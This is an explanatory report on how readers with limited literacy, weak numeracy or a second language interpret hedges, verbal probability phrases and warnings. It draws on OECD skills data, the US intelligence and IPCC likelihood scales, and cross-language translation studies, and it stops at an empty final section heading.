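# Do Hedges and Safety Warnings Reach Readers with Limited Literacy?

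## What it takes for a hedge or a warning to be understood

A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt about a statement, such as "I think" or "possibly". A probability phrase, such as "very unlikely" or "rare", states how likely something is. A warning describes a danger and what the reader should do or avoid. All three appear in chatbot answers, medicine leaflets and official reports, often without a number. The writers of these texts mostly write for everyone, but about a quarter of adults in richer countries have trouble with many everyday texts, and some people read well only in another language.

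Someone taking ibuprofen for a bad back might ask a chatbot about heartburn and get this answer: "Serious stomach bleeding from ibuprofen is rare. I think the tablets are causing your heartburn. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding, so if you see them, stop the tablets and get medical help straight away."

The reader has to turn the probability phrase, "rare", into an idea of how often bleeding happens, and that idea should be close to the intended one, which the answer never states. The hedge, "I think", applies only to the sentence about the cause of the heartburn, not to how many patients bleed. A careful reader would treat that explanation as tentative and perhaps ask a pharmacist. The warning requires the most from the reader, who has to remember it, possibly for weeks, recognise the sign if it comes, and then do two things. The warning is also conditional, and a reader who misses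 or forgets the "if" may stop a medicine for no reason.

Getting from the words on the screen to a sensible decision takes five steps:

1. Notice the message. A person looking only for "can I keep taking these?" may never reach the last sentence.
2. Decode the words. "Stools" is a hard word for plenty of people, and to some readers it means furniture.
3. Take the intended strength from them. "Rare" might stand for one patient in 10,000 in the writer's mind and one in 20 in the reader's.
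4. Connect them to the right claim. A reader who spreads "I think" over the whole answer will start to doubt the warning about bleeding too.
5. Act. Someone can understand every word and still not see a doctor, because of the cost, say, or the distance.

A study can test one of these without testing the others. If a researcher asks people what percentage "unlikely" stands for, the answers show how strong they take the word to be, but not whether they would have noticed it halfway down a leaflet, because the researcher pointed it out to them. Action is also unreliable evidence that someone understood a warning, because a person who sees a doctor about everything will pass the test without having read the warning.

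### Literacy, health literacy and numeracy

The steps require different skills. *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a 2026 OECD study, defines literacy as accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including percentages and risks. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information, and it overlaps with both. *ABCs or 123s?*, a study of older adults, gives the example of preparing for a colonoscopy. The patient has to read the instructions, but also calculate the dose of laxative and time it around food.

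Researchers have several short tests for these skills, which measure rather different things. In the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), people read 66 health words aloud and get a point for each one they pronounce correctly. According to *Exploring the health literacy status of people with hearing impairment*, a score of 18 or less corresponds to US third-grade reading or below, and 61 or more to ninth grade or above. A person can pronounce a word without knowing what it means, so REALM covers only part of the decoding step.

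The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) comes closer to measuring comprehension. In its reading part, test-takers see medical passages with every fifth to seventh word missing and pick each missing word from four options. *Low health literacy predicts decline in physical function among older adults* describes the full test as 50 of these items plus 17 number items about materials such as prescription labels and appointment slips. A score below 60 out of 100 counts as low, and 75 or more counts as adequate. Many researchers use a short form, usually with only 36 reading items, where at least 23 correct answers count as adequate.

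Another test, the Newest Vital Sign, uses the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream. Weiss (2018), in *The Newest Vital Sign*, explained that the person looks at the label and answers six questions in two or three minutes. A score of zero or one means the chance of limited health literacy is 50% or higher, while a score of four or more almost always indicates adequate health literacy. One question in the Italian version, which *Health Literacy among Non-Familial Caregivers of Older Adults* reproduces, asks how many calories the whole container holds. Another asks whether someone allergic to penicillin, peanuts, latex gloves and bee stings could safely eat the ice cream. Answering this question is quite like following a warning, because the reader has to apply a danger named in one text to another and decide what to do.

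These tests only roughly identify the same people. *Measuring Nutrition and Food Literacy in Adults*, a review, reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.62 between the food-label test and the full passage test, and 0.47 between the food-label test and REALM (1 would mean that one score predicts the other exactly, 0 that the two have no linear relation). The people described as having "limited health literacy" may therefore differ noticeably from one study to the next, so it matters which test and cut-off each study used.

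The widest gap is between reading and numbers. Housten, Lowenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of the S-TOFHLA in measuring poor numeracy*, gave 187 adults from a Houston cancer centre and a food bank the short passage test, a questionnaire rating their own numeracy, and a test of reading graphs. The researchers split both number scales at the median, so about half the sample had to score low whatever their skills. In the whole sample, 54% were low on self-rated numeracy and 50% on graph reading. Among those with "adequate" reading, the figures were 50% and 40%. Passing the reading test was therefore almost no guide to how people rated their own number skills, though it was a better guide to how well they read graphs.

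A number quiz with right and wrong answers gives cleaner evidence. Kandula, Ancker and colleagues (2011), in *A new adaptive testing algorithm for shortening health literacy assessments*, printed the results of an eight-question quiz taken by 100 people online and 62 people from New York clinics. These are four of the questions:

| Question | Correct, online | Correct, clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Which is the biggest risk: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10? | 81% | 55% |
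| Which is the biggest risk: 1%, 10% or 5%? | 92% | 81% |
| A chance of 20 out of 100 is the same as what percentage? | 94% | 53% |
| If the chance of infection is .0005, about how many of 10,000 people get infected? | 60% | 32% |

A third of people would get the top question right by guessing, so 55% is low. Yet only one person in the clinic sample scored as having poor health literacy on the short passage test. These people could read a leaflet, but many of them would have had trouble with a "1 in 1,000" printed in it. Far more of the clinic group could rank percentages than "1 in" figures.

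Other adults struggle with reading but not with numbers. In the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*, about 64% of adults who scored low in literacy, numeracy or both were low in both, 20% only in literacy and 16% only in numeracy. For that 20%, a number next to "rare" might be the easiest part of the sentence to understand.

### How many adults, and in which language

The best recent figures come from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covered people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022–23. According to *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, an average of 26% scored at or below Level 1 in literacy (under 226 points on a 500-point scale), and 25% did so in numeracy. The literacy figure ranged from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. On average, 31% scored that low in at least one of the two skills.

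Level 1 is some way above illiteracy. A reader at this level can find a fact on a single page if the question points fairly directly to it. The 9% below Level 1 can understand single sentences and very short, simple texts. Judging information by its credibility, which is close to what a reader must do with a hedge, first appears in the OECD's description of Level 3, and 57% of adults score below that level. Some of them may still understand "I think", because Level 3 tasks often involve long or dense texts and a hedge can sit in a very short sentence. But the figure is a reason to doubt that only the bottom quarter have trouble with hedges.

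The OECD found that most low-skilled adults answered most of the survey's simple sentence questions correctly, but they were slower and less reliable than other readers. Adults at Level 1 took around six seconds to judge whether a sentence made sense, while the strongest readers took around four. When decoding takes that much effort, less working memory is left for the meaning. A small word like "may" seems easy to miss, though this is a guess, since the task didn't test how people understood words of doubt.

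UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, uses a far lower standard for literacy. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026) explains that UNESCO's figure is the share of people aged 15 and over who can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Some countries give a short test, and others ask people whether they can read and write. By this measure, 88% of the world's adults were literate in 2024, and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) puts the number of adults who aren't literate at 739 million, while the UN Statistics Division's *Quality education* puts it at 754 million for 2024. Both counts leave out most of the people in the OECD's bottom quarter. The literacy rate for Latin America and the Caribbean as a whole is above 95%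 on UNESCO's measure, even though the region includes Chile, where 53% of adults are at or below Level 1. Our World in Data notes that UNESCO's figure can't show whether someone can read health instructions.

Both counts can also confuse weak reading with reading in a second language. The OECD survey tests people in particular languages, so an accountant who immigrated last year may get the same score as a native speaker who left school at 12. In Singapore, where the test was in English, 54% of adults reported a different first language, and an unusually large share of low-skilled adults scored low only in literacy.

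The problem is clearest in a group that never took the test. People who couldn't complete the background questionnaire because of language got a short "doorstep" interview, available in 43 languages, and the survey team estimated their scores from facts such as age and schooling. The OECD reports that 91% of this group came from abroad and 31% had an education beyond secondary school. They made up only 1.7% of respondents, but almost all had estimated scores at the bottom of the scale.

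The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. A good translation may be all the accountant needs to understand "unlikely", but it doesn't help the native speaker, who might do better with a shorter text or with someone reading it aloud. Many people have both problems, and researchers can't distinguish the two from a low reading score if they didn't ask about first language.

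### Calibration

Taking the intended strength from a phrase only helps if the phrase deserves it. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. Suppose a chatbot marks 100 answers with "probably", its developers intend the word to mean 70%, and 70 of the answers turn out to be correct. The phrase is then perfectly calibrated. (How close real chatbots come to this is a separate question.)

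If readers take "probably" to mean 90%, they will trust those answers 20 points too much, even though the chatbot used the word accurately. User-side calibration is this second kind of agreement, between the confidence a user takes from a phrase and how often answers with that phrase are right. A reader who misses the word and treats all 100 answers as certain will trust them 30 points too much. In both cases, the chatbot would still get a perfect score on an evaluation that ignores how readers interpret its words.

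Good calibration can also be close to useless. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and puts "probably" on every answer, the word is accurate, but it doesn't help readers decide which answers to check.

### Why a readability score can't settle it

Organisations that want to reach weak readers often run their text through a readability formula, which estimates difficulty by counting things like the length of words and sentences. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, a common one, aims to give the US school grade a reader would need:

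grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives "This drug may harm your liver" a grade of about 0.5, easy enough for a child starting school. "This drug will harm your liver" and "This drug won't harm your liver" get the same score, because the formula uses only the number of words, syllables and sentences. Each version is one sentence of six words and seven syllables, so the score doesn't reflect the change in meaning from "may" to "will" or "won't".

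A readability formula can even push an editor in the wrong direction. "Liver damage is unlikely" scores at grade 9.6 and "Liver damage is likely" at grade 6.6, so reversing the meaning makes the text three grades easier by this measure. Replacing "unlikely" with "rare" lowers the grade to 3.7, but the two words may not suggest the same risk to a patient. Single sentences exaggerate these differences because the formulas are meant for longer passages, but the formulas don't measure meaning at any length.

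A high readability grade is still a useful sign of difficult text. Long sentences full of long words are hard for slow readers, and cutting them probably helps with decoding. But the grade is calculated from the text alone, so a low grade is not evidence that readers took "may" as a real possibility or "unlikely" as a small one. To find that out, researchers need to ask people, for instance by having them explain the message in their own words.

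## Probability words in English: tests of the US intelligence scale

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of policy planning at the State Department asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had agreed on the wording, what odds they had in mind. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shook the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

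Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign numbers to the words. Their first chart had 11 phrases, but they decided that their evidence couldn't justify such fine distinctions. The second had five, from "almost certain" (about 93%) through "probable" (75%) and "chances about even" (50%) to "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin. They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban modifiers like "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the "poets", resisted, and one complained of "bogus precision". The chart never became an official glossary, and the CIA's editors wrote in a note on Kent's essay that the effort to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

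The idea returned after two much bigger failures. According to NIU, the US National Intelligence University, the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to demand checks on how analysts express uncertainty. The first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) followed in 2007, and the current one dates from 2015, with later amendments. In ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives analysts two sets of phrases for likelihood:

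| Phrase | Alternative | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." Here "high confidence" describes the basis for the judgment and "unlikely" describes the attack, but a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

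### How 924 people read the phrases

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the scale on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from real US intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared twice. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the percentage the writers had in mind.

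The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to the full table of ranges, and a third could hover the mouse over a phrase to see its range. The last group saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

| Format | People | Average overlap with the standard | Best estimates inside the standard's range |
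|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 236 | 32% | 59% |
| Link to table | 231 | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hover | 225 | 40% | 65% |
| Words with numbers | 232 | 66% | 82% |

The 66% and 32% are averages of how much the reader's range overlaps the standard's, not the share of people who understood. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the standard defines it as 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points and together cover 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or about 53%. Ranges that don't touch get a negative score.

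This formula gives readers lower scores for being precise. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 65–70% is within the standard's 55–80%, but scores 5/25, or 20%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, called the measure "unduly punitive" and re-analysed the data with another one, and the effect of format remained. The best estimates are a fairer guide to how people did with the words alone. They are less alarming, though about two in five still fell outside ranges that are 15 to 25 points wide.

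The link and the hover box did little, mainly because many people ignored them. Only 47% of the link group ever opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. In the hover group, 46% reported using the feature, even though the instructions mentioned it. Overlap was somewhat higher among people who used these aids at least once (44% for the link and 49% for the hover box). Readers often seem not to notice a definition that is one click away, and slow readers have even more reason to skip a table.

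The result for words with numbers should also be discounted somewhat. The researchers asked what the authors meant by "very unlikely" while "5–20%" was on the screen, so participants could copy the two numbers without any sense of how big such a risk is. Perhaps surprisingly, 18% of best estimates still fell outside the printed range. The experiment does show that people use a number printed right beside the word, and a study in 24 countries found the same advantage for climate reports. Wintle and colleagues didn't test whether the number helps anyone make a better decision.

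### Numeracy, education and literacy

Participants also answered five numeracy questions. Those with higher scores tended to show more overlap, but the correlation was modest (0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.33) and left most of the variation between people unexplained.

Wintle and colleagues left the words-only group out of this calculation, so the correlation covers only people who had some access to the official ranges. It can't show whether numerate people understand a bare "unlikely" any better, since they may have been better at using the ranges or more willing to look them up. It also doesn't show whether the bracketed numbers helped less numerate people less, because it pools the other three formats.

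The results are also harder to interpret because everyone had to answer in percentages. A person might understand "very unlikely" well enough to stop worrying without knowing what percentage to write down. Some participants gave answers in an impossible order, such as a lowest value above their best estimate, and the researchers had to rearrange them. Either carelessness or trouble with the numbers could explain these answers.

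The researchers found no statistically significant effect of education. This doesn't show that weak readers understood the phrases as well as strong readers did, because nobody took a reading test and schooling is a poor substitute for one. An immigrant accountant, for example, may have a degree but little English. The participants had also signed up to hear more about a research project and then completed an online survey in English. Probably few of them were weak readers, so even a large effect confined to weak readers could have gone undetected. An earlier study of climate phrases, which Wintle and colleagues cite, did find a correlation with education.

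The education result therefore provides almost no evidence about limited literacy, and the numeracy result is at most a hint about people who struggle with numbers. The same gap exists outside intelligence reports. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, described conveying uncertainty to non-scientists as "still an under-researched field".

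### Why readers disagree about the same word

Part of the disagreement comes from the words themselves, which cover ranges with blurred edges. Psychologists describe this with a membership function, which gives each percentage a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase fits it. For one reader, "likely" might fit 70% perfectly (1), 55% only partly (0.5) and 20% not at all (0). For another, it might fit 85% best. Teigen (2022) reports in the review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that groups agree fairly well on average, but individuals differ more than most people realise. Translations of "not certain" into percentages vary especially widely, from 5% to 70%.

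Wintle and colleagues also asked 809 people what the seven phrases meant to them outside any sentence. Their interpretation of "roughly even chance" matched the standard almost perfectly. On average, they put "unlikely" at 22% and "likely" at 75%, both inside the official ranges. They gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the standard does, and "almost certainly" a lower one. A warning that describes a tiny risk in words may therefore suggest a larger one.

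Readers also interpret the word using what they already know. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota note in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (2020) that it can be sensible to treat "unlikely" rain differently in London and in Madrid. The listener is using the base rate, which is how often it rains in each city. But if the forecaster has already accounted for the base rate, the listener counts it twice.

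The same phrase can also suggest different probabilities depending on the severity of the outcome, such as an infection or a death. Politeness may be part of the reason. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may say "possibly" to soften the news, and Teigen reports that patients often recognise this. Those patients have learned to read the word as a higher probability, which is right when a doctor is being tactful but makes them overestimate the risk when a writer means "possibly" literally. Someone reading in a second language might take the tactful doctor's "possibly" literally and underestimate the risk, though this is a guess.

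### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can suggest about the same probability and still lead to different decisions. "There is a small chance of a landslide" draws attention to the landslide happening, while "a landslide is unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. Researchers can detect this difference by asking people to explain such statements. People explain why a tennis player has "a chance" of winning by mentioning her strengths, and why it is "uncertain" that she will win by mentioning her opponent's strengths.

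In an experiment that Teigen describes, people advised a woman on a new migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. People take both phrases to mean about a 30–35% chance. Of those who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

Juanchich and colleagues found a similar effect in a game in which 55 people from a university's participant pool decided whether to evacuate an area. Each person made 48 decisions, half based on phrases like "unlikely" and half on phrases like "a small probability". They had rated the two sets as equally probable before the game. Participants failed to evacuate before a landslide in 11% of decisions with the "unlikely" set and 6% with the "small probability" set. But they evacuated needlessly in 17% of decisions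 with the "unlikely" set and 31% with the "small probability" set, so they made more mistakes overall with "a small probability".

They still earned more points with it, because they lost 50 points for a missed landslide and only 5 for a needless evacuation. With different penalties, "unlikely" could have earned more. "A small chance" looks like the better choice for warning about a rare but deadly danger, but using it for a trivial side effect might put people off a useful medicine.

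Teigen cites a study in which Chinese–English bilinguals showed weaker direction effects in their second language. They were not necessarily weak readers, but the finding suggests that non-native speakers may pick up less of the hint that native speakers get from "unlikely".

Another drawback of "unlikely" is that best estimates for it varied far more than those for "likely" in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, with standard deviations of 20.7 and 13.0 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a negative phrase draws attention to something not happening but leaves unclear what happens instead. Some participants may also have missed the "un-", which would reverse the meaning. If so, slow or hurried readers would probably be most at risk, but the experiment doesn't show whether participants misread the word or understood it differently.

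Surveys that ask people to translate probability words into percentages, such as Wintle and colleagues', could also make ICD 203 look closer to ordinary usage than it is. Teigen's review describes "extremity effects", which appear when people instead choose which outcome a word should describe. Suppose a bus always takes between 20 and 40 minutes, and passengers have to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the bus will take … minutes". Many would choose something like 50, which never happens, over 38, which happens occasionally. Yet under ICD 203, "unlikely" events should happen 20–45% of the time. The same person may translate "unlikely" as 22% in a survey but reserve the word in everyday speech for things that never happen.

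### The case for words

Defenders of probability words accept that the words are vague, but argue that the knowledge is often vague too and that a number would disguise this. A doctor can honestly say that flu is "likely", but "70%" suggests a calculation that nobody made. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) describe the fear that numbers create "illusions of rigor" and the worry that, for many people, reasoning with numbers is like speaking a second language.

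The honesty argument is weaker than it looks. Members of Kent's board disagreed about Yugoslavia by as much as 60 percentage points rather than sharing a vague estimate, and "serious possibility" hid this from them as well as from their readers. A writer who wants to avoid false precision can also print a range such as "5–20%", which shows the reader how imprecise the estimate is. According to Teigen, listeners mostly seem to want numbers, even though speakers prefer to give words, but the preference for numbers weakens when the probabilities are uncertain.

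From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added scores out of ten to its probability phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that staff at first resisted, worried that readers would think someone had calculated the numbers, but then got used to them. This suggests that writers can adapt to adding numbers, but the account comes from the manager who promoted the change and doesn't show how rigorous readers thought "1/10" was.

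Words also have an advantage when the writer wants to give advice. "Some possibility" steered Marianne's advisers more clearly than a percentage did. This helps only if the writer means to steer readers and steers them correctly, and an analyst who takes "unlikely" from an official table may not mean to give any advice.

The second worry, that some people find numbers hard to understand, is hardest to answer for readers with weak number skills. Many of the clinic patients who took Kandula and colleagues' quiz could rank percentages but couldn't convert 20 out of 100 into one. Such a reader might use "very unlikely (5–20%)" to see that one risk is smaller than another without grasping how large either is. Keeping the words beside the numbers gives that reader another clue, and lets someone who reads poorly but is good with numbers use the percentages. But it also makes the sentence longer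 and denser, and we can't tell from Wintle and colleagues' volunteers whether the benefit outweighs the added difficulty for people with limited literacy.

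## The climate panel's likelihood words in other languages

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a scale much like the American intelligence one, but its phrases have to work in more than one language. The panel publishes its reports in the UN's six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Its authors take their phrases from a table that ties each one to a range of probabilities, and the panel prints the table in its reports for readers:

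| Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | more than 99% |
| very likely | more than 90% |
| likely | more than 66% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| unlikely | less than 33% |
| very unlikely | less than 10% |
| exceptionally unlikely | less than 1% |

Some of these ranges overlap. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", because "likely" has no upper limit. The scale also conflicts with the one used in US intelligence reports. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale but "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's, and an 85% chance is "very likely" on the US scale but "likely" on the panel's.

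Authors can also state their confidence in a finding, using separate terms such as "medium confidence". According to *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, they generally add a likelihood phrase only when confidence is high. *Confident likely or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes that the panel had not updated these rules since 2010, despite complaints that the differences between its scales were unclear.

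### Readings in 24 countries

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, found that people interpreted the likelihood words differently from the panel even when they had the table. The participants were students and other members of one university, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), and a nationally representative sample of Americans gave the same result in 2012.

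The psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues then tested the panel's likelihood words in other countries and published the results in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Each person read eight sentences from IPCC reports, including one saying that heatwaves would "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave a best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, with a lower and an upper limit. One randomly chosen group could consult the panel's table, while the other saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

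| Phrase | Estimates inside the IPCC's range, with the table | Estimates inside the range, words with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| likely | 38% | 48% |
| very likely | 19% | 37% |

In all 25 samples, people interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority put the "very likely" sentence about heatwaves at around 70%. Mother Jones gives averages of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely", but doesn't say which of the surveys they come from.

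An average of 41% for "very unlikely" doesn't mean that a typical reader took the phrase to mean about 41%. If two-thirds of readers answer 15% and the rest miss the "un-" and answer 90%, the average is 40%. Careless answers also pull averages towards the middle, because someone who misjudges a phrase near the bottom of the scale has far more room to err upwards than downwards. So part of the pull towards 50% may come from people who misread the phrase or didn't try very hard.

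Printing the range helped most with the two extreme phrases, roughly doubling the share of estimates that fell inside it. It also made interpretations more similar across languages. Even with "greater than 90%" on the screen, nearly two-thirds of the estimates for "very likely" fell outside the range. Wintle and colleagues, using the same kind of format, found that 82% of best estimates fell inside the American ranges. The IPCC's extreme ranges are only ten points wide, which probably explains some of the gap.

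Budescu's summary doesn't give the participants' level of schooling or reading ability, and Fordham describes them only as volunteers. The survey is good evidence that the problem occurs across countries, but it doesn't show whether people with limited literacy benefit as much from the printed range as others do.

Another remedy is to change the definitions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built two new scales from the percentages that American participants gave for the bare phrases, and tested the scales against the British and Australian answers to the IPCC sentences. The panel's ranges contained 27% of British and 25% of Australian estimates, while the new scales contained between 41% and 50%. Some of that gain comes from widening the ranges, since one new scale defines "very likely" as 75–100%.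 The same scale defines "likely" as 40–75%, so the word could describe an outcome with less than an even chance of happening.

The panel could still print the ranges in its next science report. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of the first draft for August to October 2026.

### Britain and China

A scale based on American usage may also fit other languages badly. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) gave the seven IPCC phrases to 110 psychology students in London and 84 in the Chinese province of Shandong, without any table or climate sentence. The Chinese students saw the wording from the panel's 2007 Chinese report, which mistranslated "unlikely" as *bù kěnéng* ("impossible"). About half of them (51%) correctly read this as a probability of zero.

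Harris and colleagues replaced that phrase with a better translation and still found a gap. For the phrases other than "about as likely as not", the British students' answers were on average 32 points away from 50%, and the Chinese students' only 20. The Chinese students' median reading was 70% for "very likely" and 50% for "likely", so "likely" meant no more to them than "about as likely as not". The British students did better, but only two of the 110 gave answers inside the panel's range for all seven phrases.

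The researchers repeated the test on 80 people in Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan, China, and the Chinese medians for "likely" and "very likely" were again 50% and 70%. A lack of education can't easily explain this, because 83% of the Chinese group had at least an undergraduate degree, compared with 54% of the British. But the Chinese readers did better on "very unlikely", matching the panel's range significantly more often than the British did. One person in the study was overheard deciding to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive. Someone who struggles with reading could easily make the same mistake by noticing the strong first word and missing the second.

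Budescu emphasises how stable the pattern was across languages, and Harris and colleagues emphasise how much two countries differed. The studies measured different things, so their findings are compatible. If readers in one country take "very likely" to mean 85% and readers in another take it to mean 70%, both groups are below the panel's 90%, but they are also 15 points apart. The direction of the error and the benefit of printed numbers were stable across languages. Budescu's own results also imply that the languages differed, since printed numbers brought them closer together.

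A few wild guesses hardly move a median, so Harris and colleagues' medians also reduce the concern about careless answers. Their participants saw no climate sentences, so scepticism about climate change can't be the whole reason for the pull towards 50%.

### The translated word or the reader

Chinese readers could differ from British ones because *kěnéng* is a weaker word than "likely", or because they think or talk about probability differently. Harris and colleagues say their studies can't separate these two explanations. A study of accountants published ten years earlier used a design that could separate them.

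Doupnik and Richter, in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, took 16 English phrases from the International Accounting Standards, which had an official German translation. American accountants gave a percentage for each English phrase. Among German-speaking accountants, 62 rated the same English phrases and 109 rated the German translations. Any difference between how Americans and German speakers rate the same English phrase must come from the readers. If the two German-speaking groups rate a phrase and its translation differently, the wording is the likely cause.

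Doupnik and Richter found that Americans and German speakers differed significantly on nine of the 16 English phrases, while only four translations differed from their originals. The phrase "virtually certain" showed both differences. Americans put it at 92% and German speakers reading English put it at 86%, but German speakers put the translation, *so gut wie sicher*, at 92%. The German text therefore gave German readers the same impression as the English text gave Americans.

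Doupnik and Richter call the difference between readers an effect of "language-culture". But the English words may simply have felt weaker to the German speakers because they were reading a foreign language. When 31 accountants rated the phrases in both languages, eight pairs differed significantly, and in all eight the German phrase got the more extreme number. Nationality by itself made almost no difference among German, Austrian and Swiss accountants. All the accountants were qualified professionals, and relatively few of the Germans who received English questionnaires returned them, so those who did may have been the more confident readers of English.

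The best evidence on translated words comes from *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022), which recruited 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. Participants imagined drawing a tile at random and winning a prize if it was orange. They saw a phrase such as "likely" and coloured squares on a 10-by-10 grid to show how many tiles would be orange. This kind of picture, called an icon array, lets people express a probability without writing a number, so it is promising for people with weak number skills, though the study didn't measure numeracy.

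The phrases were hard to translate. For each language, three native speakers translated 18 phrases. All three agreed on eight phrases in French and eight in German, but only three in Arabic and one in Mandarin. One Mandarin participant complained that they could not fully understand the phrase for "plausible".

Seven Mandarin phrases differed significantly from the English ones, compared with three in German and two each in French and Arabic. The two Arabic phrases, for "probable" and "probably", were about 15 and 10 points away from the English. For "likely", "probable" and "probably", Mandarin speakers coloured 22 to 25 fewer squares than English speakers did. The word for "probable" was *kěnéng*, which the IPCC uses for "likely". Harris and colleagues mention earlier research in which Chinese speakers used *kěnéng* for probabilities from 20% to 95%.

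Much of the problem with "likely" seems to lie in the particular words rather than in a general Chinese habit of avoiding extreme answers. Mandarin speakers gave more extreme answers than English speakers for both "highly likely", where they coloured 13 more squares, and "little chance", where they coloured nine fewer.

Poor word choices cause the same problem in European languages. In this study "likely" was translated as *possible* in French and *möglich* in German, both meaning "possible", and readers coloured 20 fewer squares for the French word and 26 fewer for the German. The German word *wahrscheinlich* is a closer match, and didn't differ significantly from "probable" in this study or from the Americans' "likely" in Doupnik and Richter's. A translator could fix the German sentence by using *wahrscheinlich*, but none of the three Mandarin words was a close match.

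### Reading in a second language

Many people never get a translation and have to read the English. Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025), in *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, had 229 Polish speakers rate 29 phrases in both Polish and English. Thirteen phrases differed significantly, some rated higher in English and others in Polish, and the average difference was only two points. The largest gap was between English "certain" (79%) and Polish *pewne* (94%), which resembles the gap among the German accountants. But "expected" was rated higher in English (77%) than in Polish (68%), so a second language doesn't weaken every word.

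Another 281 people, mostly students, then made eight choices, in Polish or English, between a sure 15 złoty (about the price of a small latte) and a lottery for a larger prize, with the chance of winning described in words. In one lottery, it was "uncertain" that they would receive 61.20 złoty. The researchers paid each person for one choice. Language made no significant difference to how often people gambled (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.39).

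This result limits the claim that using a foreign language in itself makes people take more risks. Earlier experiments found this effect with gambles described in numbers. Milczarski and colleagues couldn't test whether English reduces people's usual caution, because their participants weren't cautious in Polish either. The result also doesn't show that people with poor English understand "uncertain", because the researchers excluded anyone who rated their own English below 5 out of 10.

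How much English someone uses seems to affect how finely they distinguish its likelihood words. Nissen and Meuter (2023), in *The impact of bilinguality and language context*, asked Russian speakers to rate how much pairs of doctors' opinions differed, such as "Your leg is probably broken" and "Your leg is possibly broken". The 21 who lived in Australia sorted the English words much as native speakers did, while the 17 who lived in Russia, and used English less, made fewer fine distinctions. The finding is tentative because the groups were small, but patients reading in a second language need these distinctions.

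### The readers and languages left out

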